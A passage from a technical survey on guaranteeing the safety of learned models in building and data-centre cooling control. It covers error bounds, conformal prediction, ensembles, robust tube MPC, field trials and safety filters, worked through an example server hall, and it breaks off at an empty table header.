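The steepest change in the records gives only a lower limit on *L*_f, so an upper limit has to come from physics. Even with a good value, the error bound grows quickly with distance from the data. Suppose a network predicts the cooling of the example hall to within 0.02 °C per minute at a command of 0.5, and neither the network nor the hall has a slope above 1.1. The slope of the error could then be as high as 2.2, so the error could be 0.24 °C per minute at a command of 0.6 and 0.68 at 0.8, which is almost as much as the worst-case load. If an engineer could justify a limit of 0.1 on the slope of the error, for example because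 a physics model already explains most of the behavior, the bound at 0.8 would be 0.05 °C per minute.

### Conformal prediction

*Conformal prediction* requires no limit on the plant's slope, norm or noise. The engineer sets aside *n* recorded transitions that the model has not trained on and computes a score for each, such as the size of the prediction error *s*ᵢ = ‖*x*ᵢ₊₁ − *f̂*(*x*ᵢ, *u*ᵢ)‖. Let *q* be the score at position ⌈(*n* + 1)(1 − δ)⌉ when the scores are in increasing order. Then

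Pr[ *s*_new ≤ *q* ] ≥ 1 − δ.

With 99 transitions and δ = 0.05, *q* is the 95th smallest error. The result requires the new score to be *exchangeable* with the old ones, meaning that every order of the *n* + 1 scores is equally likely. The model can be of any kind, including a neural network.

This probability applies to one new prediction, so covering many steps takes a lot of data. Nath, Srinivasan and colleagues (2026), in *Pixels to Proofs*, divide δ equally among the steps of a plan. For 20 steps and a total risk of 5 percent, each step may fail with probability at most 0.0025, and *q* is infinite unless there are at least 399 calibration transitions. A 1 percent risk over a year of five-minute steps would take about 10.5 million transitions, or 100 years of records. Conformal prediction can therefore calibrate a short plan, but it cannot replace a worst-case bound for a plant that runs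 for years.

Feedback also undermines exchangeability. A controller that optimizes over a model tends to choose inputs for which the model is too optimistic, since those appear to save the most energy. The model's errors in operation can then be larger than its errors on records from the existing controller. Successive errors are related, because the same hot room or faulty sensor affects many steps in a row. The plant also changes as coils get dirty and operators replace servers, so a bound based on last year's errors may be too small for this year.

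Srinivasan, Leeman and Chou (2026), in *Safety Beyond the Training Data*, give each calibration score a weight *w*ᵢ that shrinks with its distance from the planned state and input. Weighted conformal prediction then guarantees

Pr[ *s*_new ≤ *q* ] ≥ 1 − α − Σᵢ *w̃*ᵢ *d*_TV(*S*ⁱ, *S*^new),

where *w̃*ᵢ are the weights after scaling and *d*_TV is the total-variation distance, which measures how much the joint distribution of the scores changes when the new score and the *i*-th one trade places. The last term is the price of a shift in conditions. It is zero if the scores are exchangeable, but nobody can calculate it from the calibration data, because it depends on the distribution of errors that have not yet occurred. Srinivasan and colleagues add a further term for deviations from the planned trajectory and sum the risks over all steps. In simulations of a car with four state variables and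 a quadcopter with twelve, they report better safety than with a fixed error bound, particularly outside the training data.

Nath and colleagues apply ordinary conformal prediction to *latent world models*, which compress camera images into short vectors and predict how those vectors change. A second network Σ(*s*, *u*) estimates the shape of the error at each vector *s* and input *u*, and the conformal step sets its size:

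{ *e* : *e*ᵀ Σ(*s*, *u*)⁻¹ *e* ≤ *q* }.

The planner builds a tube from these sets and keeps it within the region where most of the calibration data lie. The researchers prove that the true trajectory stays in the tube with probability at least 1 − δ, provided the errors in operation are exchangeable with those in the calibration data. They support this assumption by calibrating on runs with varied starting points and goals.

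The tests of the planner used simulated robot tasks, with 35 random starts and goals for each. In a task that required a robot arm to keep its gripper below 9 cm, the planner stayed within the limit in 94 percent of trials with tubes and 31 percent without them. In a task with a rope and an obstacle, the rates were 100 and 69 percent. In a third task, every version of the planner that included the constraint in its plan satisfied it, with or without tubes. The tubes clearly helped in the first two tasks, but even the rope task's 35 safe trials out of 35 are compatible with a true failure rate of 8 percent.

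Two other recent methods change which scores must be exchangeable. *Conformal Constraint Tightening for Chance-Constrained Motion Planning with Unknown Dynamics* (2026) calibrates on whole planning problems instead of single prediction errors. This removes the need to divide the risk among steps, but future problems must resemble the calibration problems. *Conformal Koopman for Embedded Nonlinear Control with Statistical Robustness* (2026) suggests collecting scores by simulating a model fitted to the plant's data. Its theorem assumes these scores are exchangeable with future ones from the real system, so any gap between simulator and plant can invalidate the bound.

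### Ensembles

A cheaper and very common measure of uncertainty is an *ensemble*, a group of neural networks that learn the same task from different random starting weights. Luo and colleagues used one in their chiller-plant trials. If the *E* networks predict μ₁ to μ_E, with average μ̄, their spread is

Σ̂ = (1/*E*) Σₑ (μₑ − μ̄)(μₑ − μ̄)ᵀ.

This formula contains no term for the true plant. Networks trained on the same records can make the same mistake, such as ignoring the effect of a valve, and their spread is then small even though the error is large.

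A guarantee from an ensemble requires the assumption that small disagreement between its networks means small error. *Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics* (Frauenknecht, Kesper and colleagues, 2026) makes this assumption explicit. It defines a "certain set" of states and inputs where the disagreement is small compared with the noise that the networks predict. Within this set, it assumes that the average prediction has no bias and that the networks do not underestimate the noise. Under these assumptions, it proves that the predicted regions contain every possible trajectory. The controller plans only within the certain set.

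They checked the prediction method on a simulated cart that balances a pole. All 100,000 simulated runs stayed inside the predicted regions, but the test assumed that the noise limit and the smoothness constants were known. In practice these are often unknown, so the learning experiments used a simpler calculation, which they acknowledge breaks the formal guarantee. This version still led to far fewer violations than an earlier ensemble method on the cart and a simulated drone. Ensemble disagreement is a useful warning sign, but a worst-case proof that uses it depends on an assumption that can fail even when the models appear to agree.

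### A region without data

The assumptions matter most where the plant has never operated. Schoellig and colleagues illustrate this with a car on terrain of height 0.01 cos(18*p*) at position *p*, with no measurements over part of the road. A regression on periodic functions of exactly the right form predicted the unmeasured terrain accurately, with a narrow uncertainty band. A Gaussian process with a kernel tuned to the data gave a wider band there. With the wrong functions or the wrong kernel settings, both methods predicted poorly and gave bands that were too narrow.

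The bounds described above also behave very differently in such a gap:

| Bound | Where there are no data | What it relies on there |
|---|---|---|
| Set membership or ellipsoid, linear model | Widens only as a linear model allows | The plant remains linear |
| Gaussian process | Widens up to a maximum, sooner for a short-range kernel | The kernel and the norm bound |
| Lipschitz | Widens in proportion to the distance from the data | The limit on the plant's slope |
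| Conformal, one fixed radius | Does not widen | Errors there resemble the calibration errors |
| Conformal, weighted by distance | Becomes infinite with too few points nearby | Errors change smoothly |
| Ensemble | Often widens, but need not | Networks disagree where they are wrong |

In the weighted method of Srinivasan and colleagues, a calibration point at exactly the planned state and input has weight 1, and more distant points have less weight. For α = 0.05, there are too few calibration points if the weights add up to less than 19, and the error bound is then infinite.

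Suppose the measurements in the example hall cover only commands of 0.4 and 0.5, and a stuck water valve limits cooling to 0.7 °C per minute. The set-membership estimate gives a lower bound of 0.95 °C per minute at full command. Under the worst load of 0.8 °C per minute, the hall would warm by 0.1 °C per minute even at full command, and it would eventually pass 27 °C despite the supposed guarantee. A conformal bound with a fixed radius, calibrated on the same two commands, would not reveal the problem either.

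A Lipschitz bound would give a range that includes the true cooling at full command, 0.7. The cooling at a command of 0.5 is between 0.45 and 0.55. If it never falls as the command rises, and never rises with a slope above 1.1, then the cooling at full command is between 0.45 and 1.10. But 0.45 is less than the worst load, so with this bound the controller can't guarantee safety at any temperature. The engineer has to measure the cooling at high commands first. That is easy in this hall, because a few minutes at full command on a mild day only make the air colder, and the measurement would reveal the stuck valve. An optimizer that saves energy by avoiding high commands would probably not run this test unless someone instructed it to.

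## Robust predictive control with a learned model

An error bound protects a plant only if the controller's plans leave room for the error. *Robust MPC* does this by planning for every disturbance in the disturbance set instead of a single forecast. In *tube MPC*, a widely used form, the controller plans one trajectory and surrounds it with a band called the tube. The plant's actual trajectory stays inside the tube as long as every disturbance is in the set.

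### From a plan to a tube

Suppose the example hall has no ramp limit on its cooling command, so that temperature is its only state. The forecast load is 0.6 °C per minute. Forecast and model errors together add or subtract at most 0.2 °C per minute, so the worst case is still 0.8 °C per minute.

The controller starts with a *nominal plan*, the trajectory that the hall would follow if the forecast were exactly right. For a linear plant with planned state *z* and planned input *v*, and leaving out the forecast load, it is

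*z*ᵢ₊₁ = *Az*ᵢ + *Bv*ᵢ.

The real plant also receives a disturbance *d*ᵢ from the disturbance set *W*, so *x*ᵢ₊₁ = *Ax*ᵢ + *Bu*ᵢ + *d*ᵢ. A *correcting feedback* adjusts the planned input in proportion to the gap between the real state and the planned one:

*u*ᵢ = *v*ᵢ + *K*(*x*ᵢ − *z*ᵢ).

Subtracting the plan from the real trajectory gives the error *e*ᵢ = *x*ᵢ − *z*ᵢ, which follows

*e*ᵢ₊₁ = (*A* + *BK*)*e*ᵢ + *d*ᵢ.

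The planned input has dropped out, so an engineer can work out the range of the error before the controller has made any plan.

If the feedback in the hall raises the command by 0.5 for every degree above the plan, it halves the error each minute. Starting from zero, the error can reach 0.2 °C after one minute, 0.3 °C after two and 0.35 °C after three. It can never exceed 0.2 × (1 + ½ + ¼ + …) = 0.4 °C, so the tube extends 0.4 °C to each side of the plan. Without feedback, the error could grow to 2 °C in ten minutes. Feedback that removed the whole error each minute would shrink the tube to 0.2 °C, but it would also pass every sensor fluctuation directly to the fans and valves.

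For a general linear plant, the set of possible errors after *i* steps is

*R*ᵢ = *W* ⊕ (*A* + *BK*)*W* ⊕ … ⊕ (*A* + *BK*)ⁱ⁻¹*W*,

where ⊕ adds every member of one set to every member of the other. The plan then has to satisfy *tightened constraints*,

*z*ᵢ ∈ *X* ⊖ *R*ᵢ and *v*ᵢ ∈ *U* ⊖ *KR*ᵢ,

where *X* and *U* contain the permitted states and inputs, and ⊖ keeps only the points that remain permitted whatever error one adds. In the hall, the planned temperature may reach 26.8 °C one minute ahead, 26.7 °C two minutes ahead, and so on down toward 26.6 °C. A plan that stays at or below 26.6 °C is safe at any length. The feedback can also add or subtract up to 0.2 from the command, so over a long plan the planned command must stay between 0.2 and 0.8. A better model with errors of at most 0.05 °C per minute would give a tube of 0.1 °C, and the plan could then go up to 26.9 °C.

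These constraints don't cover what happens after the plan ends. With the ramp limit back in place, a plan could end at 26.9 °C with a command of 0.3, although the highest safe temperature for that command is 26.0 °C. The plan therefore has to end in a *terminal set*, which lies within the constraints and is invariant under some simple feedback. Without the ramp limit, one such set in the hall runs from 26.2 to 27.0 °C. A feedback that halves deviations from 26.6 °C keeps the hall inside it, because a deviation of 0.4 °C becomes at most 0.2 + 0.2 °C a minute later. The plan must end far enough inside the terminal set to leave room for the tube.

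The controller replans every minute from the latest measurement, so a feasible plan must exist each time. Aswani, Gonzalez and colleagues (2011), in *Provably Safe and Robust Learning-Based Model Predictive Control*, prove that one does by constructing it. They take the rest of the old plan, add the feedback's response to the disturbance that has just occurred, and append one step of the terminal feedback. Suppose the old plan put the hall at 26.65 °C in three minutes, the highest value that the 0.35 °C tube allows, and the first minute then turns out 0.2 °C warmer than planned. Two minutes later the feedback has reduced this difference to 0.05 °C, so the new plan reaches 26.70 °C at that point, which is exactly the limit for two minutes ahead, where the tube is 0.30 °C wide. The same calculation works for every other step. If the first plan is feasible, a feasible plan therefore exists at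 every later step (*recursive feasibility*), and the hall will never exceed 27 °C.

The proof assumes the controller measures every state. Aswani and colleagues allow for bounded sensor noise by adding it to the disturbance set. Noise of up to 0.05 °C would widen the hall's tube from 0.4 to 0.5 °C. States that no sensor measures, such as wall and rack temperatures, need a separate estimate with its own error bound.

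### Learning in the objective

A learned model can help such a controller choose cheaper plans without having any influence on the tube. Aswani and colleagues call their version *learning-based MPC*. It keeps two models and applies the same candidate inputs to both. A fixed linear model with a fixed disturbance set enforces the tightened constraints. The second model adds a learned correction *O*,

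*x̃*ᵢ₊₁ = *Ax̃*ᵢ + *Bu*ᵢ + *O*(*x̃*ᵢ, *u*ᵢ),

and the controller uses it only to calculate the cost of a plan. The correction can come from a simple regression or a neural network, and it can change at every step.

The learned model might predict that the load in the hall rises every weekday at eight, so the controller would cool the air a little beforehand. If the servers are idle one Monday, the early cooling wastes some energy, but the plan still satisfies the constraints under the fixed model. The guarantee therefore holds despite any learning error, provided that the real plant stays within *W* of the fixed model. The researchers also tested this on a quadrotor. They deliberately made the learning algorithm unstable so that it learned a wrong model, and the controller still kept the quadrotor from crashing.

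The disadvantage is that the safety margin never shrinks. Aswani and colleagues prove that if the data are varied enough and the learned correction can represent the true dynamics, the inputs converge to those of an MPC that knows the plant exactly but has the same tightened constraints. The hall's controller would still have to plan for 26.6 °C after ten years in which no recorded disturbance exceeded 0.05 °C per minute.

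Simply moving the learned model into the constraints would increase the margin. If the only known bounds are that the plant is within 0.2 of the fixed model and that the learned correction is at most 0.1, the learned model could be wrong by up to 0.3, and the tube would grow to 0.6 °C. Learning can narrow the tube only if the learned model has its own error bound.

Engineers also have to determine the fixed disturbance set. Aswani and colleagues consider it unrestrictive to assume that the error is bounded, since a continuous error is always bounded when the states and inputs are. This shows that a bound exists, but not how large it is. They suggest that engineers could compute the set from the errors left over after fitting the model, but this would miss a stuck valve if the records contain no high commands. In a simulation of a jet-engine compressor, they used a sounder method, deriving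 the bound from the known equations and adding a safety margin chosen by judgment.

### Learning in the constraints

In the other design, the learned error bound determines the tube. *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration* (2018) introduced a well-known example, *SafeMPC*. Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues (2019) extended it to reinforcement learning tasks in *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration and Reinforcement Learning*. They start from a known model of the plant. A Gaussian process learns that model's error *g* and gives a band of width βσ on each side of the predicted error.

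At each step the controller plans two trajectories that start with the same input. The *safety trajectory* consists of ellipsoids that contain every state the band allows. These ellipsoids must satisfy the constraints and lead back to a safe set, where a known backup controller can satisfy the constraints forever. The *performance trajectory* optimizes performance on the task, using a rougher estimate of the uncertainty. The ellipsoids are large where the controller has little data and shrink as data accumulate, so the controller can gradually enter regions it first had to avoid.

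Koller and colleagues guarantee that all constraints hold at all times with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ limits the chance that the band is ever wrong. For a Gaussian process, they derive the band from a bound on the norm of *g*, but engineers usually have no way to work out that bound. They also assume that the present state and input fully determine the next state, so a hall with a changing server load would need an extra safety margin for that load. They tested the method on an inverted pendulum and a cart that balances a pole, both far simpler than a cooling plant.

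Suppose a learned bound of 0.05 °C per minute lets the controller plan for 26.9 °C in the example hall, but the true disturbance is still up to 0.2 °C per minute. One bad minute can take the air to 27.1 °C, which exceeds the limit and leaves no feasible plan, so recursive feasibility is lost too. If the controller continues the old plan with its feedback, the air can reach 27.3 °C. With the fixed tube, the controller would have planned for 26.6 °C, and the same disturbances would have taken the air to 27.0 °C at most. The 0.3 °C violation equals the extra room gained from the learned bound. Checking the bound against new measurements would not have prevented the violation, because the first measurement to show that the bound was wrong was already above the limit.

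*Learning-Based Model Predictive Control* (Hewing, Wabersich and colleagues, 2020) sorts research partly by what the controller learns, such as the prediction model or the cost and constraints. A learned prediction model can appear in the objective, the constraints or both, so this classification does not settle whether safety depends on the learning. When engineers know a plant's physics fairly well, keeping the learned model out of the constraints seems the better default. The exception is a plant whose fixed disturbance bound is too large to allow any safe plan. If disturbances in the example hall could reach 0.5 °C per minute, the worst load would be 1.1 °C per minute, more than the cooling can remove. A more accurate forecast with a valid error bound might then make a guarantee possible, but only if the true load never exceeds 1.0 °C per minute.

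### The Berkeley experiments

The Berkeley group tested learning in the objective on a real heat pump, which cooled a computer laboratory while students used the room (Aswani, Master and colleagues, 2012, *Reducing Transient and Steady State Electricity Consumption in HVAC*). The controller estimated the heat from people and equipment with a single temperature sensor and corrected its predictions accordingly. It used 30 to 70 percent less energy than two-position control, which switches the unit on and off around a setpoint. The researchers used simulations to help compare the controllers under the same weather and occupancy, so these percentages depend partly on a model.

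*Energy-Efficient Building HVAC Control Using Hybrid System LBMPC* (Aswani, Master and colleagues, 2012) describes the second test, which covered most of Sutardja Dai Hall, a university building of about 13,000 square meters. The existing controller held the supply air at a constant temperature, while the new one chose among three temperatures between 11 and 17 °C. The new controller did not adjust the chiller, because the chiller also served a nanofabrication laboratory with tight tolerances. Based on 8 days with the new controller and 22 with the old one, the estimated energy saving was 1.53 MWh a day, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.02 to 2.07.

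Much of this saving may not have required learning. Aswani, Krioukov and colleagues (2012), in *Quantitative Methods for Comparing Different HVAC Control Schemes*, compared both controllers with a simple schedule for temperatures and reheating:

| Controller | Change in energy use per day | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Simple schedule | −1.16 MWh | 0.08 |
| Learning-based MPC | −1.53 MWh | 0.002 |

If the figures are taken at face value, the schedule achieved three quarters of the other new controller's saving, but the evidence that it saved anything is weaker. The table compares each of the two with the old controller and does not test the difference between them.

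The predictive controller had to keep the predicted temperature of every zone between 66 and 78 °F (about 19 to 26 °C). The researchers measured comfort differently, by recording how far and for how long each zone was more than 1 °F beyond its setpoint and averaging this over all zones. They found no significant difference from the old controller, but eight days are too few to conclude that comfort was the same, and a few hot rooms can have little effect on an average over a whole building.

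Aswani and colleagues describe learning-based MPC as robust because it uses a tube, but the optimization problem they give for Sutardja Dai Hall has none. It applies the 66 and 78 °F limits directly to the fixed model's predictions, without a disturbance set, tightened constraints or a terminal set. The fixed model came from a six-hour experiment that started at midnight, with two hours at each supply-air temperature. Because the controller used the method's two models without its robustness guarantee, the building trial is good evidence of energy savings but no evidence of worst-case protection.

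### Later tests in buildings

Field tests have since confirmed that predictive control with models fitted to data can save energy in real buildings. *NeurOpt* (2020) used neural networks to model a two-story, ten-zone building in Italy, and reported lower energy use and better comfort than with the default controller. *Field demonstration of predictive heating control for an all-electric house* (2024) describes tests in an occupied house in Indiana in early 2023, when outdoor temperatures fell as low as −15 °C. The controller cut daily heating energy by an average of 19 percent (confidence interval 13 to 24 percent).

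A controller can repeatedly violate its limits if its model leaves out something important. *Humidity-Aware Model Predictive Control for Residential Air Conditioning* (2024) compared a model that included humidity with one that considered only temperature, in a real house. The simpler model ignored the cooling energy needed to remove moisture from the air. When the controller had to keep electric power under a limit, that model led to more frequent, longer and more severe violations. Such errors are especially bad for a tube because they all have the same sign on a humid day. In the example hall, a disturbance of 0.2 °C per minute that keeps its sign takes the error toward the full 0.4 °C, whereas disturbances that alternate in sign largely cancel.

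*Comparative Field Deployment of Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (2025) tested both methods on home heating and cooling. Reinforcement learning needed less engineering work but had drawbacks in model accuracy and operational robustness. The difficulties included starting the controller safely and a mismatch between the inputs it chose and how they were implemented in practice. A tube-based predictive controller would have to treat that mismatch as another disturbance, even if its learned model of the building were perfect.

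Corrective feedback can also be unavailable when the plant needs it. Rousseau, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Flexibility of Buildings*, studied a building that sells flexibility to the power grid by committing to raise or lower its heating power on request. While meeting that commitment, the building may be unable to correct its indoor temperature unless it can trade power during the day. Their planner therefore includes a feedback rule, like the *K* in a tube, for the corrections that remain possible. They tested it on measured data from an occupied home but did not control the home. Allowing for feedback increased the flexibility the building could offer. Ignoring uncertainty sometimes looked profitable but caused considerable discomfort, and allowing for uncertainty mattered most when the building could not trade during the day. In earlier work on an occupied house,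 they had found that errors in the building model restricted flexibility more than errors in the weather forecast, mostly because the model ignored the residents' behavior.

Rousseau and colleagues use chance constraints instead of worst-case limits. Chance constraints suit comfort requirements because indoor climate standards explicitly permit violations up to a certain probability, as Parisio (2014) notes in *Implementation of a Scenario-based MPC for HVAC Systems*. Building researchers therefore have less reason to use a worst-case tube than operators whose servers shut down above a certain temperature.

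### Computing time and plant size

For a linear plant, tube MPC takes hardly more computation in operation than ordinary MPC. The engineer calculates the tube beforehand, and the optimizer receives the same problem with tighter limits. Even that calculation is manageable for hundreds of states, because a limit of the form *c*ᵀ*x* ≤ *h* requires only the width of the tube in one direction:

margin after *i* steps = Σⱼ max { *c*ᵀ(*A* + *BK*)ʲ*w* : *w* ∈ *W* }, with *j* from 0 to *i* − 1.

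Planning 20 steps ahead for a plant with 200 inputs means optimizing 4,000 values. With a linear model and a convex cost, ordinary solvers can usually finish well within the minutes available in a cooling plant. Google's server-floor controller, which doesn't use a tube, replanned for dozens of air handlers every 30 seconds.

The terminal set is harder to compute. Aswani and colleagues note that an exact description of the largest one can require infinitely many inequalities, though a finite number can approximate it to any desired accuracy. That number can be very large for a plant with many states. A smaller, simpler terminal set is also safe, but the controller then rejects some plans that would have been safe.

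A nonlinear learned model slows the search for the optimal plan. In the compressor simulation, with four states and a 100-step plan, learning-based MPC took 0.9 seconds per step, compared with 0.3 for linear MPC. But as long as the learned model appears only in the objective, the constraints remain linear. Aswani and colleagues point out that the controller can then find a safe plan by solving a linear problem, even if it has no time to find the optimal one.

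SafeMPC's optimizer has to recompute the tube for every candidate plan, because the tube depends on where the plan goes. For a plant with 100 states, each ellipsoid in the tube takes about 5,000 numbers to describe. The Gaussian process also needs more memory and computation as records accumulate. A year of five-minute steps gives 105,120 data points, and the matrix of similarities between them would have 11 billion entries, or about 88 gigabytes in double precision. Engineers therefore use fewer points or an approximation, and the error bound has to cover the approximation too.

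When equipment can only be on or off, the number of possible plans grows exponentially with the number of units and time steps. The controller in Sutardja Dai Hall could choose among three temperatures once an hour for four hours, which gives 3⁴ = 81 possible plans, and a desktop computer checked them all in under a second. Ten chillers and pumps that can each switch on or off once an hour would have 2⁴⁰ possible plans over the same period, about a trillion. Optimization software can rule out most of them without checking each one, but the time this takes varies greatly from one problem to the next.

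Splitting the plant among several controllers makes each problem smaller. *Distributed Model Predictive Control of Buildings and Energy Hubs* (2021) tried this in NEST, a Swiss research building, with one controller for a heat pump and its water tank and another for a single residential unit. The rest of the building used far more heat than the unit, and its demand largely determined the tank's temperature. A guarantee for the tank would have needed a bound on that demand, which neither controller could influence. A standard controller ran the backup heating in case the heat pump failed.

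Another option is to do the optimization in advance. *Explicit MPC* divides all possible states into regions and stores the best input rule for each, but the number of regions grows exponentially with the number of constraints and the length of the plan (Wu and Drgoňa, 2026). A neural network can imitate the optimizer and run orders of magnitude faster, but it usually loses the deterministic guarantee. In *Topological Feasibility Guarantees for Differentiable Predictive Control*, Wu and Drgoňa instead train a network directly on a model of the plant and derive conditions under which a finite number of training samples is enough to prove that the network satisfies the constraints. In their simulations, violations fell to zero as the number of samples grew. Their proof assumes that the plant follows the model exactly, so it would need to include a disturbance set to cover a real plant.

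## Safety filters around a learned controller

Robust MPC builds its guarantee into the optimizer, so the controller has to be an MPC. A *safety filter* can give the same kind of guarantee to any controller. It sits between the controller and the plant and checks each proposed input. If the input is provably safe, the filter passes it on. Otherwise, the filter changes it as little as possible to make it safe.

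Suppose the example hall is at 26.2 °C, its last cooling command was 0.5, and a learned policy proposes 0.4 to save energy. The heat load could rise to its worst value, 0.8 °C per minute, at any moment. After a command of 0.4, the fastest possible ramp is 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, so the air could warm by 0.4 + 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 1.0 °C. That would take it to 27.2 °C, above the 27.0 °C limit, so the filter rejects the proposal. A command of 0.45, followed by 0.55, 0.65, 0.75 and 0.8, would limit the warming to 0.35 + 0.25 + 0.15 + 0.05 = 0.8 °C and take the air to exactly 27.0 °C. Any lower command could break the limit, so the filter returns 0.45.

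This calculation needs the temperature, the last command, the ramp limit and the worst-case load, but no information about the policy. The result would be the same if the 0.4 had come from an untrained neural network or a random number generator. An engineer can therefore retrain or replace the policy without redoing the proof. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018) note in *Linear model predictive safety certification for learning-based control* that such a filter can even check a human operator's inputs.

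### Computing the safe set in advance

*Hamilton-Jacobi reachability* works backward from the states that violate a constraint to find all the states from which a violation is unavoidable. In discrete time, it assigns each state a value

*V*(*x*) = min { *m*(*x*), max_u min_w *V*(*f*(*x*, *u*, *w*)) },

where *m*(*x*) is the present distance from the limit, 27 − *T* in the hall. *V* is the smallest distance from the limit that the best controller would ever reach under the worst disturbances. States with *V* ≥ 0 are safe.

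For the hall, *V* is the highest safe temperature for the last command minus the actual temperature. At 26.2 °C with a last command of 0.5, *V* is 26.7 − 26.2 = 0.5 °C. A command of 0.4 could take the air to 26.6 °C, which is 0.2 °C above the ceiling for that command, so *V* could fall to −0.2 °C. A command of 0.45 takes the air to at most 26.55 °C, which is the ceiling for that command, so *V* stays at or above zero.

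Once *V* is available, the filter only has to look it up, and the safe set is as large as the assumed dynamics allow. Computing *V* is difficult because it normally requires a grid over all states. With 100 values per state variable, the hall needs 10,000 grid points, while a plant with six state variables needs a trillion. *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (Wabersich, Berkel and colleagues, 2025) puts the practical limit at fewer than six state variables. A server floor with dozens of temperatures far exceeds that limit.

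### Barrier functions

A *control barrier function* *b* avoids the grid. It is a formula that is zero or positive on a safe set, and every state in that set must have a permitted input that satisfies

*b*(*f*(*x*, *u*)) − *b*(*x*) ≥ −α(*b*(*x*)).

Here α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0 and α(*r*) ≤ *r*. The condition lets *b* fall, but never below zero, so the plant cannot leave the safe set. At each step the filter solves

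minimize ‖*u* − *u*_des‖² over *u*, subject to the barrier condition,

where *u*_des is the input that the policy proposes. With disturbances, the condition has to hold for every *w* in *W*.

The value *V* is itself a barrier function, but *b* can also be a simpler formula that describes only part of the largest safe set. The filter then blocks some inputs that would have been safe. Finding any valid formula can be hard when the plant is nonlinear or has many coupled constraints.

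The choice α(*b*) = *sb*, with *s* between 0 and 1, lets *b* lose at most a fraction *s* of its value in one step. In the hall, *b* = *V* = 0.5 °C before the policy's proposal. For *s* = 1, the filter returns 0.45 as before. For *s* = 0.6, at least 0.2 °C must remain after the worst minute, and the filter returns 0.5. For *s* = 0.2, it returns about 0.57. A smaller *s* therefore makes the filter intervene earlier, while some margin remains.

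Wabersich and colleagues construct *b* from any convex invariant set that contains the origin in its interior. They use *b*(*x*) = 1 − γ(*x*), where γ(*x*) is the factor by which the set must be scaled to put the state *x* on its edge. This lets them use fast methods that approximate invariant sets. For a simulated chain of five pendulums with ten state variables, one such method took about a second, whereas a classical method for computing the exact set had not finished after 24 hours.

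They also tested the filter on a real electric motor, with two currents as its state. The controller acted every 150 microseconds, and solving the optimization in advance for 127 regions kept the filter's longest possible computing time to 28.04 microseconds. Smaller values of *s* led to earlier and smoother corrections, as intended. This is good evidence that a filter can run on industrial hardware. However, their safe set came from a linear model without disturbances, and the motor ran at constant speed. In a cooling plant, where decisions are minutes apart, the number of states is usually a bigger obstacle than computing speed.

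### Predictive filters and their backup plans

A *predictive safety filter* never computes the large safe set. At every step it looks for a *backup plan*, a sequence of inputs that starts as close as possible to the policy's proposal and leads to a small terminal set:

minimize ‖*u*₀ − *u*_des‖² over *u*₀, …, *u*_N₋₁

subject to *x*₀ = the measured state,

*x*ᵢ₊₁ = *f*(*x*ᵢ, *u*ᵢ) and *g*(*x*ᵢ, *u*ᵢ) ≤ 0 for *i* = 0, …, *N* − 1,

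*x*_N ∈ *S*_f.

The calculation that gave 0.45 solved a problem of this kind. The backup plan was the ramp up to 0.8, and the terminal set *S*_f contained the states at or below 27 °C with a command of at least 0.8. For plants with disturbances, Wabersich and Zeilinger tighten the constraints with a tube, as in robust MPC.

The filter's optimization problem resembles the one in MPC, but only the first input depends on what the policy proposes. The remaining inputs form a backup plan that the plant may never follow, because the filter computes a new one at the next step. For a linear plant with linear constraints, the filter needs about as much computation as ordinary MPC.

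A predictive filter is useful only if it always finds a plan, which it does for the same reason that robust MPC is recursively feasible. Suppose it has just planned commands of 0.45, 0.55, 0.65, 0.75 and 0.8 and applied the first. A minute later the air is at or below 26.55 °C. The rest of the old plan adds at most 0.25 + 0.15 + 0.05 = 0.45 °C, so it keeps the air at or below 27.0 °C. That plan is now one minute too short, but the filter can append another minute at 0.8. The load cannot exceed the cooling at that command, so the hall stays in the terminal set. The extended plan therefore satisfies every constraint, and the same argument applies at every later step.

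This argument holds whatever the policy proposes, because the proposal appears only in the filter's objective and not in its constraints. A bad proposal can change the first input the filter chooses, but it cannot make the old plan infeasible. The argument does require a safe starting state, disturbances within the stated set, an invariant terminal set and, for a general linear plant, the tube's corrective feedback.

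Wabersich and Zeilinger also allow a terminal set that the plant may later leave, provided that a known controller would satisfy the constraints forever from any state in the set. The optimization can then become infeasible later, so their algorithm stores the last successful plan and follows it, using feedback to correct deviations, until the optimization finds a new one. If it finds none before the stored plan ends, the known controller takes over. The stored plan would also be useful if the solver crashed or ran out of time.

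### Shielding

*Shielding*, which comes from research on reinforcement learning, overrides a policy whenever its action would be unsafe. In the predictive version that Schoellig and colleagues describe, the shield simulates a fixed backup controller from the state that the proposed input would lead to, rather than optimizing a backup plan. If the simulation satisfies the constraints and ends safely, the shield applies the proposed input. Otherwise it applies the backup controller's input.

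A backup controller for the hall could raise the command by 0.1 every minute until it reaches 0.8. With this backup, the shield rejects a command of 0.4 for the same reason as the predictive filter, but it applies 0.6, while the predictive filter applies 0.45. One simulation at the worst load is enough here because more heat never makes the hall cooler later. Without this property, the shield would have to check a tube of possible trajectories.

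| Method | Before operation | At each step | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hamilton-Jacobi | Largest safe set, on a grid | Looks up a value | Grid grows exponentially with the number of states |
| Barrier function | A valid formula *b* | Optimizes one input | Finding *b* for a complicated plant |
| Predictive filter | Small terminal set, and a tube if there are disturbances | Optimizes a plan of *N* steps | Computing time for nonlinear plants |
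| Predictive shielding | Backup controller and a set it keeps safe | Simulates the backup | Blocks whatever this one backup cannot rescue |

The predictive filter seems the natural choice for a plant with many states and a roughly linear model, since the minutes between decisions leave enough time to solve the optimization problem.

### The filter's own model

A filter can work with an untrusted policy, but it requires a model of the plant with a valid error bound. An engineer with such a model could use MPC instead, which would often be the better choice. But a filter's model can be much cruder than one used to save energy. In the example hall, it consists of a worst-case load, a cooling rate and a ramp limit. The policy can learn separately about electricity prices, chiller efficiency and how people use the servers.

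A filter with a poor model can do more harm than no filter. In *Verifiable Model-Free Safety Filters via Reinforcement Learning*, Yin, Lu and colleagues (2026) simulated a cart that balances a pole and added noise to its controller's proposed inputs. They compared three filters, each over 100 runs. The first was a predictive filter with a linear approximation of the cart's dynamics, the second was an ordinary neural network, and the third had the form of a small optimization problem with learned constraints. The table gives the percentage of time steps with a violation.

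| Filter | Holding still, noise 5 | Holding still, noise 8 | Following a target, noise 5 | Following a target, noise 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
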